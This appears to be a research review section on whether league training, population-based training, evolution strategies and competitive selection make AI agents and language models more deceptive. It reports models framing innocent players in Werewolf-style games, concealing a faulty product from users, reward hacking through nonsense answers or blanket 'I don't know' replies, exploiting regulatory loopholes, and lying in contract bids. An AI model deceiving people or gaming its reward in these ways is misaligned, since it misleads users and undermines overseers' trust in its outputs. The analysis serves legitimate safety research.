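### Whether a league makes its agents harder to exploit

A league trains many exploiters of this kind but lets their targets respond. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters, so exploitation would look common if counted across all its players. But the main agents became harder to exploit as training went on. The main exploiters did worse against them, and the main agents did better against 17 strategies that the league had never trained against.

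The pattern of wins supports the same conclusion. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which player A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. New main agents mostly beat old ones, whereas an exploiter typically beat some players and lost to others. There were more exploiters than main agents, which inflates the difference, but this explains far less than the 15,000-fold gap.

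Playing old opponents also reduced forgetting. In another test without exploiters, agents trained by plain self-play had an average worst win rate of 46 per cent against their own past versions. The figure was about 70 per cent for agents that trained against past versions, either alongside self-play or instead of it. A trick that once worked against a self-play agent could therefore work again later.

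In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals discussed a game in which AlphaStar closed a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit. He credited reinforcement learning in general but "especially" the exploiters. This is one example from the system's designer, but it illustrates the mechanism, in which an exploiter attacks through the gap until the main agent learns to close it.

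The protection was incomplete. AlphaStar's online opponents did not know whom they were playing, so they could not study its habits over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues say they did not measure how well it would resist opponents who could. Some Grandmaster players still beat it easily with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with towers built near the opponent's base. The later system in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

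Exploiters also need enough training to be a threat. When the *TStarBot-X* team rebuilt the league with less computing power, each training period would have taken more than ten days if its exploiters had trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's. Exploiters with fewer steps could barely keep up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training continued. A league that gives its exploiters too little training may therefore provide little protection.

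Agents trained in a population to play capture the flag did well on new maps, but two professional game testers learned to beat them by studying them on a single map. The testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours of practice on the one map, they could win consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25 per cent of the time.

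An agent may also become robust to one group of opponents and remain weak against another. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small networks to play the card game Exploding Kittens in leagues, comparing five training recipes over ten runs. Agents that kept playing fixed outside opponents during training were the hardest to beat for outsiders, which included a rule-based program and two language models. But they placed 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff against other trained agents. The game's hidden cards allow bluffing, but the main results concern win rates, not deception.

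A league's main agents are therefore harder to exploit, provided that the exploiters are strong and resemble the opponents the agents will later face. The experiments do not show whether the main agents mislead others more. A league should favor feints that work on many opponents over those that work on only one frozen opponent, so it could produce agents that are better at deception in general even as narrow tricks become less common.

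### Language models in games of hidden roles

Researchers have recently begun to count deceptive statements in experiments with language models. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on games in which a hidden minority tries to avoid discovery. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers vote each day to eliminate a suspect, while the werewolves among them pretend to be villagers.

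The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. GRPO then rewarded it for winning and compared eight playthroughs of each starting position. The main experiment trained a single learner rather than a population. The learner controlled one player, frozen copies of its earlier self played its teammates, and a larger frozen model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side.

A separate language model, which was not told the stage of training, labelled speeches that the learner's team made while playing the hidden side. It counted an accusation as deceptive only if the speaker knew the accused player was innocent.

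| Qwen3-4B on the hidden side | Before training | After imitation | After 180 GRPO steps | After 240 GRPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches accusing a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Games won against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Games won against an unfamiliar model | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

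The model moved from false statements that other players could check towards accusations that the game record could not disprove. It became more deceptive by some rows of the table but not by others. The figures for falsehoods leave out one game, Undercover, where hidden players describe the other side's secret word as if it were their own. After 180 steps, they did this in half of their speeches.

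Framing innocent players more often did not always lead to more wins. Between steps 180 and 240, false accusations rose while the hidden side's win rate against Gemma-3-27B fell by more than ten points. The hidden side's gains from GRPO also disappeared against the unfamiliar opponent, while the majority side's gains carried over, so the problem was specific to the hidden role. Much like AlphaStar's main exploiters, the learner seems to have found what worked against the opponent it trained with. He et al. suggest that a more diverse pool of opponents may be needed to teach deceptive strategies that transfer. That possibility is the main reason to worry about leagues in this setting.

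The model also learned to hide by copying its opponents. The share of hidden-side speeches that nearly repeated an opponent's words rose from 2 per cent to 45 per cent after 120 steps, then fell back to 3 per cent. In one game of Chameleon, where the hidden player doesn't know the word that everyone else shares, the model repeated another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. Counting false statements would miss much of this behaviour, because a copied clue can fit the secret word.

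Outside the games, He and colleagues tested the model as an assistant with a reason to conceal bad news, such as a faulty product. The model told outright falsehoods in 47 per cent of conversations after imitation training and in 31 per cent after 240 steps of GRPO. Partial lies, in which the model concealed something or avoided the question, rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

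The study included two other kinds of training, which could have tested the effect of different opponents. In one, the model controlled its whole team against Gemma-3-27B. In the other, self-play, it controlled both sides. Self-play improved the win rate as quickly as the main method at first, but collapsed after about 90 steps, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit. He et al. report deceptive speech only for the main method. Labelling deceptive speech in the self-play games from before the collapse would provide a first comparison.

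Other studies reward deception more directly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. The Minion chose an innocent player, and the reward depended on whether the other players, all frozen language models, voted for that player. Over training, the share of votes for the chosen player rose by 2.1 to 28.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In four repeated runs with one model, the rise ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points.

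Zhang and colleagues measured where the votes went, but did not label which of the Minion's statements were false. An innocent person received more votes because of what the Minion said, which fits the definition of deception fairly well, but the size of the effect depends as much on the listeners as on the speaker. None of these runs used a population. Training was less reliable when the researchers rewarded only the result in full games of Werewolf. The average reward rose to about 0.88, then fell to about 0.38.

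In *SocialGym* (2026), the set of games that He and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37 per cent against copies of itself. The werewolves were the same model in both cases and only the listeners differed, so a fall in successful deception during self-play could simply mean that the listeners had improved.

Researchers using poker and negotiation have mostly studied questions other than deception. As evidence that self-play can improve reasoning, He et al. cite SPIRAL, which trained language models by self-play on two-player games including Kuhn poker, and MARSHAL, which used cooperative and competitive games. They also describe a 2026 study in which Hua et al. trained a separate model on each of six negotiation and coordination tasks and examined whether skills carried over. They cite no deception rates from these studies.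 Kuhn poker would be especially suitable for measuring one, because player 2's ideal bluffing rate is known exactly.

The experiments measured deception in language models trained without a league, but not in the strong agents trained in leagues. In the table, "no population" means that training neither copied agents from one another nor kept a pool of separately trained opponents.

| System | Optimiser | Population | Payoff structure | Behaviour seen | Rate, if known |
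|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Imitation, then policy gradient | League of 12 learners, no copying of winners | Two players, one wins | Feints, reported second-hand | Not measured |
| Capture-the-flag agents | Policy gradient with PBT | 30 agents, weaker ones copy stronger ones | Two teams, one wins or they draw | Ambushing, following, defending | Deception not measured |
| Pluribus | Regret minimisation and search | No population | Six players, one's gain is others' loss | Bluffing with weaker cards | Not given |
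| DeepNash | Replicator-style gradient | No population | Two players, one's gain is the other's loss | Disguising the rank of pieces | Not given |
| Cicero | Imitation and self-play planning | No population | Seven players who can form alliances | False promises | Not given |
| Attackers of simulated runners | Policy gradient | One frozen opponent | Two players, one wins | Exploitation through odd postures | 86% wins |
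| Attackers of KataGo | Gradient training and search | One frozen opponent | Two players, one wins | Exploitation in full view | Over 97% wins |
| *Alpha-Kitten* agents | Policy gradients after imitation | Leagues of past and fixed opponents | Two players, one wins | Strong play against familiar kinds of opponent | Deception not reported |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by He and colleagues | Imitation, then GRPO | No population in the run measured | Two teams, one wins | Framing innocents, fewer checkable lies | Framing rose from 22% to 40% of speeches during GRPO |
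| Minions trained by Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No population | Reward for redirecting votes | Steering votes towards innocents | Rise of 2.1 to 28.7 points |

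## Evolution and gradient methods compared on the same objective

Floreano's robots evolved through mutation and AlphaStar's league was trained with gradients, but their tasks were also very different. Isolating the effect of the training method requires comparing both methods on the same task. For large language models this long looked impractical, because ES seemed too inefficient for networks with billions of parameters. After Qiu and colleagues overcame that obstacle in 2025, several groups trained the same model on the same task with ES and with policy gradients.

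The model works alone in these experiments, with no rival to mislead, so reward hacking in them is only indirect evidence about deception. It shows how easily a training method finds behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason, but not whether the method would train a model to mislead a rival. Goykhman's poker experiment, described earlier, did use a game between opponents, and a genetic algorithm and a regret-based learner came to bluff in nearly the same way.

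### Rewarding nothing but short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly. Each question came with the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward fell as the model's answer differed more in length from this reference, regardless of whether it was correct, so any three symbols would score as well as "Red".

Developers often add a penalty to GRPO to keep the trained model from drifting far from the original. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every word the same probability and grows as they differ. Qiu and colleagues tried several penalty weights with GRPO and used none with ES. They ran each setting four times, and the table shows the means and standard deviations.

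| Method | Weight of the drift penalty | Reward | Divergence from the original model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, less noise | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
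| ES, more noise | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty was weak or absent. ES never did, and it earned similar rewards while usually staying closer to the original model. The averages leave out the runs that produced these strings, which may be why GRPO appears to drift least when it has no penalty.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that ES follows a smoothed version of the reward, so it favours parameters whose whole neighbourhood scores well, and when a hack depends on precise settings, few of the nearby settings also work. A single update shows how this might happen. Suppose one of the 30 noisy copies happens to score highly through a hack and the other 29 all get the same lower score. That copy's standardised reward is √29 (about 5.4). With the step size set to half the noise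 level, as in these runs, the update moves the parameters only about 9 per cent of the way towards that copy. The next 30 copies have new noise, so the hack disappears unless it also works for many of them.

The other explanation is that randomness enters the two methods at different points. GRPO picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a stray symbol can appear in one answer and earn an immediate reward. In the ES runs, every copy gave its most probable answer, so a nonsense symbol could earn a reward only if the noise had made it the most likely output.

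The update rule seems to matter here because several solutions score equally well. Nonsense of the right length gets the same reward as an equally long correct answer, so the reward cannot determine which one the model learns. The experiment is weaker evidence about hacks that score better than honest work, such as the false claims of completion that fooled some of the judges described earlier.

The sample was also small. The two ES settings total eight runs, and finding no hacks in eight runs is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an underlying rate of up to 31 per cent. The nonsense also would not have misled anyone, because a person reading the answers would notice it at once.

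### Claims to know the answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on a task closer to honesty. Models answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said whether they knew the answers. A model earned one point for a correct answer and another if its claim about knowing matched whether it had answered correctly. A model that answered wrongly therefore earned one point if it admitted not knowing and none if it claimed to know.

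To measure how well the claims separated right answers from wrong ones, Park and colleagues used

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model said it knew, F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that claims knowledge equally often in both cases scores zero, and a score of 1 is moderate. The table gives the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with H and F worked out from the published ratios.

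| Training | Correct answers | Claimed to know when right (H) | Claimed to know when wrong (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| PPO, a policy gradient | 42.9% | 47% | 35% | 0.31 |
| GRPO | 42.8% | 51% | 25% | 0.70 |
| ES | 41.9% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

ES did best overall, but it reduced false claims of knowledge only slightly more than GRPO did. Most of its lead came from the H column, because the GRPO model more often denied knowing things it got right. In a 3-billion-parameter model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 0.87 with GRPO and to 1.02 with ES. The ES models also did better when Park and colleagues switched to a single prompt that none of the models had seen in training and that allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

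Park and colleagues argue that gradient methods are poorly suited to this task because backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a gradient, handles the two questions as separate inputs. This is an obstacle to ordinary supervised training, but it doesn't rule out gradient methods in general, because a policy gradient can reward both answers jointly. GRPO's large improvement also suggests that gradient methods can work here.

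A model that wrongly claims to know something may be mistaken rather than deceptive. The experiment also rewarded accurate self-reports, so it compares how well each method teaches honesty when honesty is rewarded. It provides little evidence about what either method would teach if a false claim earned more reward.

Another experiment in the paper shows that training with ES can also lead to reward hacking. Park and colleagues rewarded the model only for matching its claim to its result, not for answering correctly. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance true. A smaller step size prevented complete collapse, but accuracy still fell to 35.7 per cent. They did not try this reward with a gradient method, so the result can't show which kind of training would lead to more hacking.

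This hack fits the neighbourhood explanation, because refusing every question takes no precise tuning. If a model refuses everything, most slightly altered copies of it probably do too. ES may therefore protect against fragile hacks but do little against crude, sturdy ones. A habit of announcing that an answer meets all the criteria, which fooled a judge in an experiment described earlier, could well be sturdy too.

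### Behaviour that the reward ignores

A language model usually begins this kind of training with habits that the new reward does not measure, and honesty may be one of them. The training method could then affect honesty as a side effect of other changes to the model.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. When they trained on one task at a time, ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy. On the arithmetic puzzles, for example, ES scored 75.1 per cent after 100 steps and GRPO 74.5. But ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, depending on the stage of training.

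Hoy and colleagues attribute most of this distance to a random walk. Each ES update contains a lot of leftover noise, and in directions that hardly affect the reward, nothing pulls the parameters back. They predict that the squared distance grows as

α²dT/N

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30), the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. ES would have moved the parameters about as far if the rewards had been random numbers.

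Most of this movement has little effect, but some of it does harm. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each round of training changed the model's answers on the other three tasks, relative to the change on the task being trained. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the difference is uncertain because the three ES runs varied so much (standard deviation 0.41). After all four tasks, the ES model had lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. On the first task alone, ES changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, in line with Qiu and colleagues' result.

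Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a clearer drawback to ES. They used ES and GRPO to train separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic puzzles, and repeatedly tested both on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. The ES model had nearly stopped improving at the puzzles after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

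Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that ES has to cause forgetting. In their four models, ES moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. They could also undo most of the individual parameter changes, starting with the smallest, and keep nearly all of the improvement on the trained task. Large parameter movement therefore need not change behaviour much, though Ba and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training on new tasks may still be riskier.

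None of these benchmarks tests honesty. Random drift does not inherently favor lying, but it could weaken a model's habit of admitting mistakes just as it could weaken its general knowledge. The ES model would then be less honest even though no one had rewarded it for dishonesty. By the definition used here, that would count as deception only if later training reinforced the false statements because they misled someone.

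The two methods also differ in how varied the trained model's answers are. Hayes and colleagues compared them on mathematics in models with up to 32 billion parameters, using gradient-trained versions released by other teams for the larger models. Gradient training often produced the better single answer, but the ES models were more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Ba and colleagues found the same pattern. On a set of difficult science questions, one of their models was right 26.9 per cent of the time after GRPO and 25.1 per cent after ES. With 32 attempts per question, it answered 88.4 per cent of the questions correctly at least once after GRPO and 95.5 per cent after ES.

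This difference could make deception more or less common under ES than under GRPO, depending on what the evaluator rewards. If it rewards a misleading answer, GRPO may make nearly every answer misleading, while ES may preserve more honest ones. If it rewards honesty, GRPO may remove rare misleading answers that ES would leave in place. A developer who samples many answers from the ES-trained model and lets a flawed judge choose among them could then select a misleading one.

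The comparisons are also sensitive to details unrelated to the choice between evolution and gradients. Two teams trained the same two small models on the arithmetic puzzles and reported very different accuracies.

| Model | Team | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
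| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Qwen model, GRPO's accuracy differs by more than 40 points between the teams, almost twice the largest gap between ES and GRPO within either team's results. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, training settings or evaluation method could explain the discrepancy. A difference in reward hacking could just as easily depend on these choices. The teams of Qiu, Hayes and Park all worked with Cognizant AI Lab, which has developed ES for language models, so an independent repeat of the short-answer experiment would be especially useful.

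### Searching for loopholes in rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward hacking with a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The model read the rules and proposed a plan, and a simulator scored the outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it and continued. The prompts never asked the model to look for loopholes.

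A variant of GRPO rediscovered 61 per cent of the historical loopholes. An evolutionary method with the same number of attempts rediscovered 53 per cent, and more of its plans matched no known loophole. Gradient training initially appeared better at finding ways around the rules.

However, the evolutionary method mutated and recombined prompts without updating the model's parameters. Sampling plans from the untrained model, with no evolution, found 54 per cent of the loopholes. The GRPO variant's advantage therefore probably came from updating the parameters, and ES might have gained from that too. A plan can also exploit a loophole without misleading anyone, by openly complying with the letter of the law.

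### What an outer loop can reward

PBT adds selection on top of gradient training, and the two together can teach behavior that the gradient alone would not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service that scores its recommendation program on how well it predicts clicks. The program can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. If training uses only the current click, the gradient does not reward changing readers. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop would reward it.

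In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the learner 0.5 more reward now but reduces its reward on the next move by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained each learner by policy gradient on its current reward only, so it should learn to defect. In this test, "cooperation" is the unwanted behaviour, because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

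Without an outer loop, the learners almost never cooperated. With PBT, which periodically copied the better learners over the worse ones, they often cooperated when the population was large and copying was frequent. In the table, a learner that keeps cooperating earns 0 each time, and one that keeps defecting earns −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and then drops to −0.5. PBT therefore ranks steady cooperators above steady defectors, and their parameters spread. The gradient reflects only the immediate gain from defecting, while the ranking also reflects how earlier choices changed each learner's situation.

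This works only if the learner that makes the sacrifice also receives the benefit, as happened here because each learner had its own copy of the environment. If they had all shared one, a single learner's cooperation would have helped everyone equally and given that learner no advantage over the others. The result depends on whose score an action changes, as it did with Vriend's two genetic algorithms.

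In the second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary gradient learners guessed zero, while PBT could produce learners that made a worse guess on one step to make the next step easier.

To test whether evolution was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT's copying step with a second policy gradient, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over several steps. The learners again learned to cooperate. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the outer update rule, and it suggests that maximising reward over several steps matters more than the evolutionary step.

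PBT produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every step, whereas the outer policy gradient did so only when it covered more than one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be benefiting from that earlier cooperation when PBT ranks it. A simple learner with no outer loop can make a similar mistake by crediting its current action with the effect of the previous one. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

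Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners to different copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner takes its place. PBT ranks the two against each other, so cooperating now helps a competitor. Swapping reduced unwanted cooperation to nearly the level seen without PBT, although small populations ranked at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

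Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 trials, programs trained with PBT became accurate sooner, but they also changed the readers' interests faster and further. Even among programs with the same accuracy, those trained with PBT had changed the readers more, provided accuracy was above 60 per cent. Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the service had developed different readerships, so a program that suited one might not suit another.

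The same mechanism could favour deception whose benefit comes later, although the simulated programs did not tell readers anything false. For example, a false reassurance might slightly lower an assistant's rating today but make the user easier to please next month. Training on today's rating would discourage the reassurance. But if a company tested several versions of the assistant for a few months each, with separate groups of users, and kept the version with the best final ratings, it could end up selecting for the reassurance, even if gradient descent had produced every version.

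## Whether competition makes language-model agents mislead others

Researchers can have language models sell, bid or campaign against one another in ordinary language, then check whether their statements are true. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that competition made the agents less honest or more harmful. To show that competition was the cause, a study has to compare competing agents with otherwise identical agents that do not compete. Most of these studies changed something besides competition, and in many the agents had more to gain from misleading a customer than from misleading a rival.

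### Training on the message that wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. Gradient training then made the model more likely to write the message that the majority chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o compared messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories with the original descriptions and flagged the messages that were false or misleading.

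| Flagged messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
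| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which look large because most of the starting rates were low. The largest, 188.6 per cent, is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15, a difference chance could easily produce. The extra misrepresentation didn't help Qwen sell more either, since simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's only 50.08 per cent of the time.

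Llama's social media posts became more popular with training but contained less disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales again rose for both models under both kinds of training, but disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases, and disinformation in elections did not change on average.

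The untrained models' results show roughly how noisy these figures are. These models wrote their messages without seeing the audience, so their rates should have been similar in the two experiments. Yet the untrained Qwen model's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66 per cent in the first and 2.70 per cent in the second. That gap is twice the rise in sales misrepresentation. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is more convincing, because its rate with comment prediction reached 4.79 per cent with both audiences.

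Competition in this study means only that the audience chose between two messages. The same model wrote each message without seeing the other, so it had no rival to mislead. A message won by appealing to the audience, and it would probably also have done well if the audience had rated each message separately. Both kinds of training used the audience's choices, so comparing them cannot show whether choosing between messages did more damage than rating them one at a time. The results fit better with the earlier evidence on fallible judges. The audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the product description, so a message that invented a silicone case could appeal to them as much as one that described a real case. The training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

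Training for competitive success does not always reduce accuracy. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained models to edit web pages so that the pages would rank first in a search engine. They used direct preference optimisation, a gradient method that makes a preferred text (here the highest-ranked page) more likely and a rejected text (the lowest-ranked page) less likely. In contests between five agents built on different models, the best trained agent came first in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with 11 per cent for its strongest untrained rival.

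Mordo and colleagues also measured the share of sentences in each edited page that followed from the original page. In most rounds, this share was higher for the trained agent than for the untrained one. The share is an imperfect measure of honesty, because adding a true fact also lowers it. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn to beat its rivals without inventing more.

The study also partly separates the effects of learning from a judge and learning from rivals. Some training pages came from one model editing the same page five times, while others came from simulated contests in which agents saw and reacted to each other's pages. Training on contests produced more wins, and both types of trained agents were more faithful than untrained agents in most rounds. The search engine probably explains the difference from El and Zou's results, since it mostly rewarded pages for matching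 the query. A false claim would help a page only if it brought the page closer to the query, whereas a customer may well prefer a product with an invented feature.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception becomes an "evolutionarily stable strategy" when agents compete for contracts. The term normally describes a strategy that rare newcomers cannot displace once almost everyone uses it, so testing for such a strategy requires a population. In the experiment, two agents bid for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o judged them only by what they said. One agent then reviewed the session, including the result and the client's feedback, and rewrote its own instructions once. The experiment had no population, and the program did not rank versions of the agent or copy the better ones.

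The scenarios made it difficult to bid honestly. In the published example, a client with $5,000 needs a website within 14 days, and neither bidder can truthfully promise that. One charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

An auditor, also played by GPT-4o, compared the agents' bids with their private information. Before the agents had rewritten anything, it found at least one falsehood in 84 to 98 per cent of sessions, depending on the model and on whether the prompt permitted deception. After the rewriting, the range was 90 to 98 per cent. These rates had little room to rise, so the main evidence for a drift towards deception is the share of turns that contained a falsehood. When the prompt did not mention deception, this share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Win rates also rose, from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent.

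Both increases are hard to interpret. The figures from before the rewriting match those Ying and colleagues report for sessions in which each agent sends a single message. With one message per agent, the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing one, yet for GPT-5 they are 94 and 64 per cent. The two bidders' win rates in those sessions add up to at most 16 per cent, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. An agent that later won more often may have learned what the client wanted to hear and won contracts that previously went to nobody. Every setting had two bidders, so the study did not test whether a lone bidder facing the same client would have lied less.

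In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues steered the rewriting by telling some agents that lies would ruin their reputation and encouraging others to deceive. The agents steered towards honesty could also win, and Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract. But the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of the honesty-steered agents' turns, perhaps because another part of the prompt still permitted deception.

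The strongest evidence that deception has an advantage comes from transferring the rewritten instructions to nine new scenarios. The Gemini and Qwen agents steered towards deception won all of them, while the Qwen agent steered towards honesty won two thirds. But the client never learned the truth about any bid, so lying could not damage an agent's reputation, despite the warning in the instructions. Promising whatever the client asks for also transfers easily, because it doesn't depend on what the bidder can do.

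### What a control without selection adds

A model's habits in rewriting prompts can change an agent's behaviour even if nothing selects for the change. Pilgrim and colleagues, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured this effect in a population that did undergo selection. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a different prompt, spent 25 rounds on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market and nothing in the other, where agents instead paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

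When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that used a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
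|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the first market, accuracy rose by 57 points with selection and by 29 points in the control, which had rewriting but no selection. The control's rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement. In the second market, accuracy with selection fell by 27 points from where it began but ended 57 points below the control, so rewriting seems to have offset part of selection's effect.

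The full Price equation separates these two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection, as in the simpler version. The second is the average change between an agent and its copies, Δz, with each agent weighted by the number of copies it leaves. This term is zero when copies are exact. In the control condition, random removal makes the first term zero on average, so the second term explains the trend. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, every agent had exactly one successor, so the first term was always zero and any change came from the rewriting. That rewriting may still have responded to success and failure. An experiment could test this by giving some agents an invented result and checking whether their new instructions become just as deceptive.

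The market that charged for tokens also shows how selection can spread a trait that no one rewards. The agents knew nothing about the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not plan around it. Selection for short answers still spread prompts that forbade any working, even though longer working made answers more accurate. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can spread undesirable behaviour without any intention behind it.

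A customer who trusted the answers would usually have believed something false, but this is not an example of evolved deception. The agents survived because they wrote little, and they would have earned the same if nobody had believed them. They also couldn't affect one another, so they couldn't have gained by harming a competitor. The result is a warning that selection for one trait can also change traits correlated with it. If admitting uncertainty takes more words than guessing, for example, a market that charges agents by the word could make them less candid without rewarding deception.

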